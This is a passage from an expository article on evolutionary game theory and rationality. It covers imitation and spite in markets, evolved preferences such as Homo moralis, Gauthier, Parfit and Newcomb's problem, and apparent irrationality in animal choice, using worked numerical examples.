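In markets, successful behaviour can also spread by imitation. Suppose two firms sell the same product, each unit costs £10 to make, and the price in pounds is 100 minus their combined output. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes 30 units, the price is £40 and each earns £900. If one firm raises its output to 45 units, the price falls to £25. That firm earns £675 and its rival earns £450.

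If the rival copies the more successful firm, both make 45 units, the price falls to £10 and neither earns a profit. A firm that went back to 30 units would earn £450, but its rival would earn £675. Schaffer showed that in a two-firm market of this kind, the ESS is the competitive output, at which price equals the cost of an extra unit. Economists usually expect this outcome only where firms are too small to affect the price.

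Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended the result to any number of firms and showed how they could reach this output without intending to harm anyone. ("Walrasian" means competitive.) In his model, firms copy an output that earned the highest profit in the previous period, and occasionally a firm tries an output at random. If these experiments are rare, all firms produce the competitive output nearly all the time in the long run.

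This happens because the competitive output is easier to reach than to leave. If all firms produce some other amount and one tries the competitive output, it immediately earns more than the rest, so they copy it. Once all firms produce the competitive output, a single firm that tries something else earns less than the rest, and nobody copies it. The market moves away only if at least two firms experiment at once.

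Suppose four firms each experiment once in a thousand periods on average, and each experiment picks one of ten outputs at random. On average, one of the firms tries the competitive output about once every 2,500 periods, but two firms experiment in the same period only about once every 167,000 periods.

Alós-Ferrer and Ania extended the argument to other situations where an agent's payoff depends on its own action and the total of all agents' actions, and where a higher total makes it less worthwhile to do more. They proved that if every agent chooses the action that would be best if it could not affect the total, that action is an ESS. For example, when fishing crews share a lake, each extra boat lowers the catch per boat for everyone. In the Nash equilibrium the crews overfish, but each holds back a little because more boats would reduce its own catch per boat. At the ESS they ignore that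 effect and add boats until the average catch per boat only just covers the cost of a boat.

Vega-Redondo's result depends on all firms having the same costs. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, proved that if costs differ even slightly, every outcome in which all firms produce the same amount will occur part of the time. This is probably because a firm with lower costs can earn the most at many different outputs, so the others copy choices that did not cause its success. In the paper's experiments, however, the competitive outcome still predicted behaviour well.

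People may also stop imitating. Daniel Friedman, Huck and colleagues found that participants tended to imitate at first but later moved towards collusion, in which firms restrict output to keep the price high. In the two-firm example, each firm would earn about £1,012 if both made only 22.5 units.

### When relative success does not matter

In some small groups, an agent cannot outdo its rivals by lowering its own payoff. *Evolutionary stability and Nash equilibrium in finite populations* (Ania 2005) proves that the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) and the Nash equilibrium coincide in two kinds of game. In one, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, as in poker, so the others gain whatever one player loses. In the other, a change of strategy always affects the player who makes it more than it affects any rival. Two farmers who choose crops for separate fields are in this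 position if neither harvest has much effect on the price the other farmer gets.

Ania also proved that if copying the most successful player never lowers the imitator's own payoff, every ESS is a Nash equilibrium, though some Nash equilibria may not be ESSs. In her example, two firms set prices, customers buy only from the cheaper one, and each extra unit costs more to make than the last. With her figures, any shared price between 2 and about 4.29 is a Nash equilibrium, but only 3.33, the competitive price, is an ESS. At a shared price of 4, each firm earns 7.5. If one firm cuts its price to 3.9, it has to serve the whole market at high cost and earns only 5.2, but its rival earns nothing.

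Selection for relative success can also lead to the worst equilibrium. Suppose each member of a team gets twice the team's lowest effort minus their own. If everyone makes an effort of 5, everyone gets 5, and nobody gains by changing. If one member then stops working, that member gets 0, which is less than before but more than the −5 the others get. Any shared level of effort is a Nash equilibrium, but only zero effort is an ESS.

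Spite also helps an agent survive only if survival depends on how the agent compares with the rivals it harms. A real firm usually closes because it runs out of money, whatever its rank. In the example with two firms, both still make a profit after one raises its output to 45 units, so neither has to close. If each also had to pay £550 in rent, the spiteful firm would earn £125 and its rival would lose £100. Even if the rival cut its output to 22.5 units to make its loss as small as possible, it would still lose £44 and have to close once its cash ran out.

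The number of competitors an agent is ranked against matters more than the size of the group. Suppose 400 people play in 100 separate four-player contests, and those with the lowest payoffs among all 400 have to leave. A player who invests 25 while everyone else invests 18.75 gets 105.8, which is more than the three rivals in the same contest get. But the 396 players in the other contests get 106.25 each, so this player ranks fourth from the bottom.

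## Can agents that do not pursue their own payoff do better, and is that rational?

An agent that cares about something other than its own payoff can end up with a higher payoff if others can tell what it cares about and adjust their behaviour to it. If they can't tell, the agent usually does worse, unless agents of the same type meet more often than they would by chance. Economists derive these results from models in which individuals inherit preferences instead of strategies. Each individual chooses rationally given its preferences, but its material payoff determines how many offspring or imitators it has. Philosophers disagree about whether such results can make it rational to act against one's own interest.

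### Refusing a low offer

In the ultimatum game, a proposer chooses how many of 10 indivisible units to offer a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the units as proposed, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about units accepts any offer of 1 or more, so a proposer who knows this offers 1 and keeps 9. Another responder resents unfairness so much that she would rather have nothing than less than 5. A proposer who knows this offers her 5, since he would get nothing if he offered less. She gets five times as much as the first responder, without having to refuse an offer.

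If proposers can't tell the two types apart, their best offer depends on the share *q* of responders who refuse low offers. Offering 1 earns a proposer 9(1 − *q*) on average, and offering 5 earns 5 for certain, so proposers offer 1 as long as *q* is below 4/9. Acceptors then get 1 and refusers get 0, and selection removes the refusers. If *q* is above 4/9, everyone gets 5. Acceptors then benefit from the refusers' presence as much as the refusers do, and an occasional low offer made by mistake leaves refusers with less than acceptors.

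Refusers can spread even if proposers don't always recognise them. Suppose refusers are rare and proposers recognise a responder's type with probability *p*. A refuser then gets 5*p* on average and an acceptor gets 1, so refusers spread if *p* is above one fifth.

Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced this kind of model, the "indirect evolutionary approach", in 1992. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (1995), Güth applied it to people who retaliate even though this can no longer undo the damage, and showed that mutants with an incentive to retaliate can be more successful than others.

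The refuser is still a rational optimiser, so her success counts only against the claim that selection favours agents whose aim is material payoff.

### Changing what the other player does

Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, gives an example with two people who fish in the same lake. If one makes an effort of *x* and the other an effort of *y*, the first gets

(10 − *y*/2)*x* − *x*².

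The more one person fishes, the less the other gains from extra effort. If two people each maximise their own payoff, each chooses an effort of 4 and gets 16. Now suppose one of them is spiteful, meaning that he puts a negative weight on the other's payoff as well as valuing his own. If each can see what the other wants, the payoff-maximiser expects the spiteful person to fish more and therefore fishes less.

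| Weight on the other's payoff | Own effort | Other's effort | Loss from own departure from 4 | Gain from the other's response | Own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 | 16.00 |
| −0.2 | 4.21 | 3.95 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 16.07 |
| −0.5 | 4.52 | 3.87 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 16.02 |
| −1 | 5.00 | 3.75 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 15.63 |

A mildly spiteful player does better because the other person backs off. The gain from this grows roughly in proportion to the player's departure from 4, while the loss grows with the square of the departure, so the gain is larger when the departure is small. Unlike the spiteful players in the previous section, these players don't need a small population or a contest for rank.

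Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved that this reasoning holds very widely. They considered games in which actions vary continuously and payoffs change smoothly, and families of "distortions" such as altruism or spite, over- or underconfidence, and concern for status. In almost every such game, and for almost every such family, some degree of distortion raises a player's payoff if others can see it. A population in which types with higher payoffs grow faster therefore never settles down to pure payoff-maximisation. They use this result against Alchian and Friedman's argument about firms. The result also implies that a firm's owner can gain by hiring a manager who wants something other than profit, as long as rivals know what the manager wants.

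The theorem doesn't determine which distortion will spread. In the lake example, the only stable weight on the other's payoff is −0.2. Once everyone has it, each makes an effort of 4.17 and gets 15.63, less than payoff-maximisers would get among themselves. But a single payoff-maximiser in that population would get even less, 15.58. If the two people were a team, and each one's effort raised the other's return by as much as it lowers it in the lake, the stable weight would be +1/3. Everyone would then get 46.9, compared with 44.4 in a population of payoff-maximisers.

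The proof also requires that players can adjust their actions in either direction. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector can't cooperate any less, and a slight concern for the other player isn't enough to make him cooperate, so a small distortion doesn't change what he does.

### When others cannot see preferences

If preferences are hidden, a rare spiteful person at the lake meets partners who expect an effort of 4 and choose 4 themselves. With a weight of −0.5, he makes an effort of 4.5 and gets 15.75, a quarter of a unit less than if he had chosen 4. *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (Ok and Vega-Redondo, 2001) shows that when types are hidden and the population divides into many groups, purely self-interested preferences resist small invasions in essentially any standard setting, and in a large set of settings they take over from any starting point. The result can fail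 in small populations because even one newcomer changes what the others expect.

The economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya compared what happens when players always, sometimes or never see each other's preferences in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). They studied games with a limited number of actions and allowed every possible preference over outcomes. If players always see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other way of playing would give the population a higher average payoff. If they never see them, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs.

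Even slight observability can matter. Suppose that everyone defects and gets 0 in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, where a cooperator gives up 1 to give the other player 3. A few mutants appear who are indifferent between all outcomes, so no choice is irrational for them. They defect unless they recognise another mutant, which they do with probability *p* when they meet one. They get 0 against ordinary defectors, as everyone else does, but average 2*p* against each other, so they spread however small *p* is.

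Heifetz and colleagues also examined a game in which players see each other's preferences with some error. Players in this game can be overconfident or underconfident, meaning that they overestimate or underestimate the return on their own effort. The payoffs have the same form as in the lake example, and with the lake's figures their formula predicts that selection leads people to overestimate the basic return of 10 by about 5%. They found similar results when players see preferences only some of the time, and when players send costly signals about their type. They couldn't extend these results to games in general, because a game often has many equilibria when preferences are hidden or seen with error.

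People may not need to see each other's preferences if they can respond to each other's behaviour. Suppose the two people at the lake meet every season, and each chooses the effort that would have been best against the other's last effort. If both start at 4, the spiteful one moves to 4.5, the other then cuts back to about 3.88, and within a few seasons they reach the efforts in the table. Alger points out that biologists who study such responses, which they call negotiation rules, have arrived at nearly the same equations.

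But repetition also helps a payoff-maximiser who thinks ahead. If she realises that the other person will cut back in response, she can hold her effort at 4.29 and earn a payoff of 16.07, without any spite. Likewise, a self-interested responder in a repeated ultimatum game may refuse a low offer now to get better ones later. A preference for something other than one's own payoff has a clear advantage only where calculation would fail, for example in a single meeting, or where an agent can't be trusted to carry out a plan once doing so would lower its payoff.

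### Mimics

If the visible signs of a preference bring better treatment, selection should favour individuals who show the signs without having the preference. Suppose responders who refuse low offers scowl, and proposers offer 5 to anyone who scowls. A mimic also scowls and gets 5, but he would accept any offer. Mimics therefore do as well as real refusers when offered 5, and slightly better when a proposer happens to offer 1. Once mimics make up more than 5/9 of those who scowl, proposers do better to offer every scowler 1, which real refusers reject, so they get nothing and die out.

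The economist Robert Frank answered this objection in *Passions within Reason* (1988). He argued that emotions such as anger and guilt are hard to fake because their signs are partly involuntary, and that people can make an effort to tell real signs from false ones. Few people bother to check when nearly everyone is honest, so cheats do well. As cheats become common, checking becomes worthwhile and honest people find each other. Frank therefore expected a mixture of honest people and cheats. This is plausible, but it depends on how hard it is to fake the signs and to check them, which modellers have assumed rather than measured. Alger cites a model by Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin in which preferences evolve together with the ability to deceive others about them.

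### Partly moral preferences

Assortment gives unselfish preferences a second route to success, which works even if nobody can see anyone's preferences. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, found that selection then favours people who combine selfishness with a kind of morality. Let *w*(*x*, *y*) be the material payoff from doing *x* when the other person does *y*. Alger and Weibull call someone *Homo moralis* if they choose *x* to maximise

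(1 − κ)*w*(*x*, *y*) + κ*w*(*x*, *x*).

The first part is the person's actual payoff. The second is the payoff they would get if the other person also did *x*, which recalls Kant's rule that people should act only in ways they could want everyone to act. The number κ, between 0 and 1, is the person's degree of morality.

The stable degree of morality equals *r*, the extra probability of meeting one's own type. A rare mutant that does *z* in a population that does *x* meets another mutant with probability *r* and a member of the majority otherwise, so its average payoff is (1 − *r*)*w*(*z*, *x*) + *r* *w*(*z*, *z*). *Homo moralis* with κ = *r* maximises this payoff. The majority is already doing whatever would be best for a rare mutant, so no mutant can do better.

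At the lake, with *r* equal to one quarter, people with this degree of morality make an effort of 3.81 and get 16.33. A few purely selfish mutants would make an effort of 4.03 but get only 16.27, because a quarter of the time they share the lake with each other. If they met others at random, they would get 16.38 and spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, *Homo moralis* cooperates if κ is above one third, and cooperators spread if assortment is above the same level.

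Morality of this kind differs from altruism, in which a person gives weight to the other's payoff. Alger compares them in a Stag Hunt, where hunting hare yields 1 for certain, and hunting stag yields 2 if both hunters do it and 0 otherwise. Suppose *r* is one quarter. A population of altruists who give the other's payoff that weight can settle into an equilibrium in which each hunts stag 40% of the time and averages 0.92. Mutants who always hunt stag would average about 1.10, so they can invade. People with the same degree of morality can't settle into that equilibrium, because they prefer always hunting stag or always hunting hare to a mixture. Alger says researchers can tell the two motives apart in experiments, because news about how the other person is doing affects an altruist but not *Homo moralis*.

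In an earlier version of *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) say that such people may refuse positive offers in the ultimatum game, as laboratory volunteers sometimes do. They insist that *Homo moralis* is not irrational, since he has a well-defined utility function, but note that his preferences over mixed strategies generally violate the axioms of expected utility.

For example, suppose two foragers each pick one of two bushes, and each gets 4 units if they pick different bushes and nothing if they pick the same one. A fully moral forager (κ = 1) asks what would happen if both did as he does. If both always pick the left bush, or both always pick the right, they get nothing. If both toss a coin, they average 2 units each. He therefore strictly prefers tossing a coin to picking either bush. Under expected utility theory, a gamble can never be better than both of its possible results.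 Counting the coin toss as a third option with its own value restores consistency, but he is then no longer an expected utility maximiser in the usual sense. When *r* is close to 1, selection can therefore favour a type that fails economists' standard test of rationality.

Assortment protects *Homo moralis*, like the cooperators discussed earlier, only while it depends on actual preferences.

### One preference for many games

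The models so far let preferences adapt to a single game, but an animal or person faces many. In *Smart Transformations*, Galeazzi and Franke (2015) generated thousands of random games with two players, two actions and payoffs between 0 and 10, and compared types that each apply one principle to every game. Some types cared about their own payoff, some about the sum of both payoffs, some about the difference between them, and some about regret, which is how much less they got than the best they could have got against the other player's action. Players couldn't see each other's type. Half of the types treated the other player's two actions as equally likely. The rest assigned no probabilities and chose the action with the best worst case by their own standard.

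Suppose action A yields 9 if the other player chooses A and 1 if the other player chooses B, while action B always yields 2. A player who assigns no probabilities and maximises the worst payoff chooses B, which guarantees 2. A player who instead minimises the largest possible regret chooses A, because choosing A could mean missing only 1 unit, while choosing B could mean missing 7.

Among the types that assigned no probabilities, only the regret type was evolutionarily stable. In a population of regret types, the regret type averaged 6.63 per game, while the type that cared about its own payoff averaged 6.46. When all types competed, the survivors were both regret types and the type that maximised its expected payoff using even odds. With rare mutations, about two thirds of the population ended up as regret types.

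This result is narrower than Galeazzi and Franke's claim that maximising one's payoff can be evolutionarily unstable. With only two actions, minimising the largest possible regret leads to the same choice as maximising expected payoff with even odds. In the example, A averages 5 and B averages 2, so both rules choose A. The three surviving types therefore behave alike, and their shares probably reflect how often mutation produces each. Selection removes the overly cautious types. The types that cared about the other player's payoff also did worse. In a population of regret types, altruists using even odds averaged 6.28 and competitive types using even odds averaged 6.31. Altruism or spite may raise an agent's payoff in a particular game where others can see it, but a fixed degree of either lowers it across many games where they can't.

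### Useful dispositions and rational acts

In the ultimatum game, a player who would rather have nothing than accept an insulting offer gets what she prefers even when she has to refuse. The philosophical question is about a player who cares only about his payoff, but would get more if others expected him to refuse such offers.

The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by limiting their own choices, as when an army burns the bridge behind it so that the enemy knows the army can't retreat. Frank argued that emotions have the same effect. He imagined a man with a $200 briefcase who would lose $300 in earnings if he went to court to recover it. A thief can safely take the briefcase if he knows that the man considers only money, but will leave it alone if he knows that theft would enrage the man enough to go to court whatever the cost.

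The philosopher David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), applied this to cooperation. He compared straightforward maximisers, who always do what is best for themselves at the time, with constrained maximisers, who cooperate with people they take to be like themselves. He assumed that people are "translucent", so that others can often but not always see their dispositions. Suppose constrained maximisers recognise each other with probability *p*, and a straightforward maximiser takes advantage of one with probability *q*. If they make up a share *s* of the population and play the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, they do better when

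*p*/*q* > 3/2 + (1 − *s*)/(2*s*).

Constrained agents must recognise each other more than twice as often as others exploit them if they make up half of the population, and more than six times as often if they make up only a tenth.

When the condition holds, a rational person would choose to be a constrained maximiser. Gauthier inferred that it is also rational to act as one, even when the person would gain by breaking an agreement. He held that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that it is rational to have.

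Derek Parfit rejected this inference in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using an example adapted from Schelling. An armed robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him completely irrational for a short time. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Parfit concluded that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally, because the man is rational to take the drug even though what he does under its influence, such as urging the robber to go ahead, is irrational.

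A defender of Gauthier can reply that the drugged man doesn't deliberate, while a constrained maximiser does, and has reasons for keeping agreements. But this doesn't show that those reasons are good ones once the other person has already cooperated. Gauthier later narrowed his view, arguing in a 1994 article that one should carry out a commitment only if one thereby does better than if one had never made it. Keeping a promise that brought help can pass this test, but carrying out a threat that has failed can't. A responder who wants only units and is still offered 1 would get nothing by refusing, so on Gauthier's later view he should accept.

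### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, the other person does not react to your choice, so the only question is how to judge it. An open box contains £1,000, and a closed box contains either £1 million or nothing. You may take just the closed box or both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put £1 million in the closed box if she expected you to take only that one, or left it empty if she expected you to take both.

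| | Closed box has £1 million | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | £1,000,000 | £0 |
| Take both boxes | £1,001,000 | £1,000 |

Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because your choice can't change what is in them and both together always contain £1,000 more than the closed box alone. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do so average £990,000, while people who take both average £11,000. It would still recommend this if the predictor were right just 51% of the time.

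People who take one box can therefore ask those who take both, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper replied that if a good predictor richly rewards irrationality, irrational people will get rich, but that doesn't make them rational. David Lewis developed this reply in his 1981 article "Why Ain'cha Rich?" He argued that people who take both boxes never had a chance of the million. Of 1,000 such people, about 990 find the closed box empty, and they would have got nothing if they had left the £1,000. The fair comparison is between people who faced the same boxes, and among them those who took both always have £1,000 more.

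The question can also be a problem for people who take one box. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in the first only if she expects you to leave the £1,000 in the second even when you can see the million. Only people disposed to leave the £1,000 will then get the million. The evidential theory also recommends taking both boxes once you can see the contents, so its followers get only £1,000 too.

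### Survival as evidence of rationality

Another of Parfit's examples turns the same problem into one of survival. A traveller is stranded in the desert, and a driver offers to take him home if he will pay a reward on arrival. The driver can tell whether the traveller means to pay. Once home, the traveller gains nothing by paying. If many travellers go through this, only those who would pay anyway survive.

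Someone who agrees with Gauthier's original view can treat this as evidence that paying is rational, but they have to judge an act by how well people with the underlying disposition do on average, including in situations that the disposition brings about. What is rational then depends on what other people happen to reward. Circular preferences would become rational if a powerful predictor gave a fortune to anyone who had them. A defender can rule out this case by counting only rewards for what people would choose, however they come to choose it. That includes the rewards given by the driver and Newcomb's predictor, but it also includes those of a predictor who enriched anyone willing to burn £1,000 for no reason.

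Parfit, Gibbard and Harper, and Lewis must hold that survival is evidence of rational action only where payoffs depend on the effects of an agent's acts, and not on what others can tell about the agent in advance. A firm that sets its prices badly in an anonymous market loses money because of those prices, so its failure counts against its decisions. But the traveller's death in the desert doesn't count against his view that paying would be pointless. These philosophers must accept that selection could remove every agent they consider rational. They can add that a rational traveller who knew about such drivers beforehand would try to become someone who pays, just as a rational person might take Parfit's drug. But selection favours people who already have the disposition to pay, whether or not they ever had a reason to acquire it.

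## Does selection give animals consistent choices and true beliefs?

Selection favours consistent choices and true beliefs only as far as they help an animal leave more offspring, which they don't always do. An animal that makes the best use of its food supply can seem to prefer B to A, C to B and A to C. Much behaviour that seems to come from false beliefs is only caution, which an animal with accurate beliefs would also show. False beliefs help in some models, mainly where an agent cannot adjust its behaviour in another way or where rivals respond to its confidence. Learning makes beliefs more accurate, but it has drawbacks for fruit flies and perhaps for bumblebees.

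### Three kinds of rationality

In a 2006 chapter called "Meanings of Rationality", the zoologist Alex Kacelnik named three kinds of rationality after the fields that use them. PP-rationality, from philosophy and psychology, is sound reasoning, and E-rationality, from economics, is consistent choice. B-rationality, from biology, is behaviour that maximises an animal's fitness in circumstances like those in which its species evolved.

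An observer watching a starling choose between feeders can test whether its choices are consistent, but cannot see its reasoning. To test for B-rationality, the observer must also know how each choice affects fitness, and usually uses a substitute such as energy gained per minute.

According to Berg and Gigerenzer's *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?* (2006), Kacelnik and two colleagues argued that the economists' axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for adaptive behaviour. They are not sufficient, since the mouse that died from eating only the reddest berries chose consistently. It is more surprising that they are not necessary, because fitness is a single quantity and an animal that maximised it should rank its options consistently. When an adaptive animal seems to choose inconsistently, the usual explanation is that the observer's description of the options leaves out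 something that affects fitness.

### Two explanations of apparent mistakes

In *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) discuss two reasons why an evolved animal might seem to choose badly. The animal may be following a rule that worked well where its species evolved but works badly in a laboratory. Or the observer may be wrong about what the animal's behaviour maximises.

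They illustrate the first with the matching law. An animal that follows this law divides its attempts between options in proportion to the rewards it gets from each, so its average success per attempt is the same for every option. (Probability matching, covered earlier, is a different habit.) According to *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal*, researchers have observed matching in pigeons, flies, mice, rats, monkeys and humans.

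Suppose a bird has 100 pecks to divide between two bushes that yield less as they empty. From *n* pecks it gets 2√*n* berries at the first bush and √*n* at the second. If the bird follows matching, it pecks 80 times at the first and 20 at the second and gets about 22.4 berries, the most it can get.

An experimenter then replaces the first bush with a feeder that gives one berry for every ten pecks. The remaining bush has a better average yield than the feeder until the bird has pecked the bush 100 times, so a matching bird makes all 100 of its pecks there and gets 10 berries. It could get 12.5 by pecking 25 times at the bush and 75 times at the feeder. The matching rule that was best with two bushes is therefore not best here.

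Houston and colleagues' second explanation is that the animal may not be making a mistake. A squirrel that carries each nut under a bush before eating it gets less energy per minute than one that eats in the open, but a hawk is less likely to catch it. The value of food also depends on the animal's condition. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* argues that differences in condition can make consistent animals look inconsistent. For example, adding a rich third feeder may change how birds choose between two others only because it leaves the birds less hungry.

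### When foods vanish

*Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) describes a more puzzling case. Its model animal gets as much energy as possible in the long run, but foods may disappear while the animal eats something else, and missing foods may return. For some parameter values, the best policy is to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C, according to *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (Nature News, 2014).

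A simpler example with fixed times produces the same cycle. Suppose an animal finds two or three of the foods below and has nothing else to eat that morning. A food remains available while the animal is eating it.

| Food | Energy | Time to eat | How long it stays if the animal eats something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 units | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| B | 4 units | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| C | 8 units | 5 minutes | 1 minute |

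If the animal finds A and B, it should eat B first. A will still be there two minutes later, so it gets 14 units in all. If it started with A, B would be gone. If it finds B and C, the one it leaves will disappear, so it should choose C. For the same reason, it should choose A over C.

Now suppose the animal finds A, B and C. Its best plan is again to eat B and then A, so adding A to a choice between B and C makes it switch from C to B. This violates a second principle, the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", under which adding an option should not change the choice between the others.

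If a rich food often reappears briefly, an animal may do better to wait for it than to start on a poor, slow meal that it would still be eating when the rich food came back. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* applies the idea to a property developer who renovates one house at a time. House B may be the better purchase when only A and B are for sale, but the possibility of buying C can make A the better choice, because the houses take different times to renovate.

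The economist Herbert Gintis told Nature News that these results were not surprising, because the animal has more than three options. In the example, it is choosing between plans: "B, then A" yields 14 units, A alone yields 10, C alone yields 8 and B alone yields 4. It always chooses the best plan available. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues likewise point out in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* that the axioms apply to one-off choices, which can include the choice of a rule for a whole lifetime, while experimenters observe single choices from a long sequence. McNamara and colleagues' model therefore shows that a rational optimiser can look inconsistent to someone who records only which food it takes first, not that selection favours inconsistent agents over rational optimisers.

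The same habit can still cause a loss in an experiment. If a researcher offers A and B on a tray and removes the tray after the first choice, an animal that takes B gets 4 units instead of 10.

### Starlings and useless information

*Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015) reports a large loss of this kind in six starlings. The birds chose between two options, each of which led to food or to nothing after ten seconds. One option gave food 20% of the time and immediately showed a signal that revealed whether food was coming. The other gave food 50% of the time, but its signals revealed nothing. The birds could not use the information, because they had to wait ten seconds either way.

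By the last three sessions, the birds chose the informative option 99.9% of the time, which lost them 60% of the food they could have had. They still preferred it when its chance of giving food fell to 15% and then to 10%, at which point they lost 80% of the food. At 5% they chose it about three quarters of the time on average, but the birds varied so much that this preference could have been due to chance. They preferred the other option only when the informative one never gave food.

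The birds understood the signals. When they could choose between the signals directly, they chose the one for certain food over the uninformative ones 83% to 89% of the time. They chose the signal for no food only 4% to 6% of the time.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the preference by how predators hunt in the wild. A predator that sees its prey is certain to escape gives up the chase and saves the time. Suppose a full chase lasts ten seconds. With the informative prey, the predator completes only the chases that succeed, so it makes one catch per ten seconds of chasing, compared with half a catch with the uninformative prey. If this explanation is right, the preference should weaken when the information arrives too late to save time. When the signals came just before the outcome, the birds no longer strongly preferred the poorer option.

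This calculation leaves out the time needed to find the next prey. With success rates of 20% and 50%, the informative prey is the better choice only if the predator finds its next prey within about 3.3 seconds. If the search takes longer, the predator does better to chase the prey it is more likely to catch. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore also assume that birds ignore search time when two options appear together, and suggest that selection has adapted birds to meeting prey one at a time. So the experiment fits the idea that starlings are applying a good rule in an unfamiliar setting, but their rule would not be best everywhere in the wild either.

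### How inconsistent are animals?

Other apparent mistakes are smaller. In *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, D'Onofrio, Gastaldi and Addessi (2025) gave twelve capuchins a choice between a favourite food alone and the same food plus a less preferred one. An animal that wants as much food as possible should take both. As a group, the monkeys preferred the larger option, but some individuals showed no preference.

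| Extra food | Time between choices | Monkeys with no clear preference |
|---|---|---|
| Liked nearly as much as the favourite | 10 seconds | 1 of 12 |
| Liked much less | 10 seconds | 8 of 12 |
| Liked nearly as much as the favourite | 30 seconds | 0 of 12 |
| Liked much less | 30 seconds | 5 of 12 |

The monkeys could tell larger amounts from smaller ones, since they preferred two pieces of the same food to one. They also chose the larger option more often when they had longer to eat. An extra piece of poor food may therefore be worth little to a monkey that will soon be offered its favourite again. D'Onofrio and colleagues suggest that the taste of the food and the monkeys' need for nutrients could explain such choices. The results for individual monkeys are less certain than the group result, because each monkey made about 60 of these choices per condition. A monkey that took the larger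 option 60% of the time would often show no statistically significant preference.

Chance can also make choices look circular. If an animal likes three foods equally and picks at random from each pair, its three choices form a cycle a quarter of the time. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), the psychologists Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered more than 20 studies of circular preferences in humans and animals, and concluded that unambiguous evidence was lacking. *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* found no circular preferences in mice choosing between rewards that differed in volume or probability. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* found that monkeys chose more consistently when they were hungry and so had more to lose from a bad choice.

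Some inconsistent choices are hard to dismiss as noise. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that nematode worms preferred odour A to odour B by about two to one when the third option was a neutral liquid. When a third odour replaced the liquid, they preferred B to A by about two to one, although only about 10% of the worms went to the new odour. The study traces this reversal to the way single sensory neurons respond to combinations of odours. The reversal may be a side effect of having a small nervous system, and it may have survived selection because it rarely matters.

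### False alarms without false beliefs

Selection acts on beliefs only through what they lead an animal to do. Suppose a rustle in the grass might be a snake. Fleeing costs an animal 1 unit of fitness, a bite costs 200, and fleeing always prevents the bite. If the probability of a snake is *p*, staying costs 200*p* on average, so the animal should flee when

200*p* > 1, or *p* > 0.5%.

If one rustle in a hundred is a snake, the animal should flee every time, although 99 of its 100 alarms are false. It loses 100 units by fleeing from all hundred rustles, but would lose 200 by staying each time.

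An animal that correctly puts the chance of a snake at 1% also flees every time, so fleeing doesn't show that an animal overestimates the danger. The unequal losses favour caution, but not false belief, which could do harm in other decisions. Suppose fleeing meant abandoning its young, a loss of 50. The animal should stay, because the risk of a bite is an average loss of only 2, but an animal convinced that every rustle was a snake would leave.

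Exaggerated beliefs help an animal that cannot adjust how much evidence it needs before it acts. If it flees only when it thinks a snake is more likely than not, it stays put at a 1% chance and risks being bitten. Selection could then favour a brain that inflates the 1% to more than 50%, although a lower threshold for fleeing would work just as well.

The psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used this distinction in "The Evolution of Misbelief" (2009). They asked whether selection ever favours false beliefs as such, and concluded that most false beliefs are breakdowns or by-products of systems that normally produce true ones. Fawcett and colleagues describe a possible by-product. Many people think a basketball player who has just scored is more likely to score again, although the data Fawcett and colleagues cite show no such pattern. Food in nature often comes in clumps,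 so a tendency to expect success to follow success could have helped foragers.

McKay and Dennett thought "positive illusions" were the best candidates for false beliefs that selection favours. People tend to overrate their abilities, their prospects and the people they love, and such beliefs may help them persist or cope with illness. Much of the evidence is correlational, so good health may cause optimism rather than the reverse. Stronger motivation could have the same effect without any illusion, if evolution could produce it as easily as the illusion.

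### When overconfidence pays

Dominic Johnson and James Fowler argued mathematically that selection can favour overconfidence in "The Evolution of Overconfidence" (2011). In their model, two individuals can each claim a resource. If only one claims it, that one gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, both are harmed, and the stronger one gets the resource. Each judges its rival's strength with some error and claims the resource if it thinks it is stronger. Overconfidence spreads when the resource is valuable enough compared with the harm from fighting.

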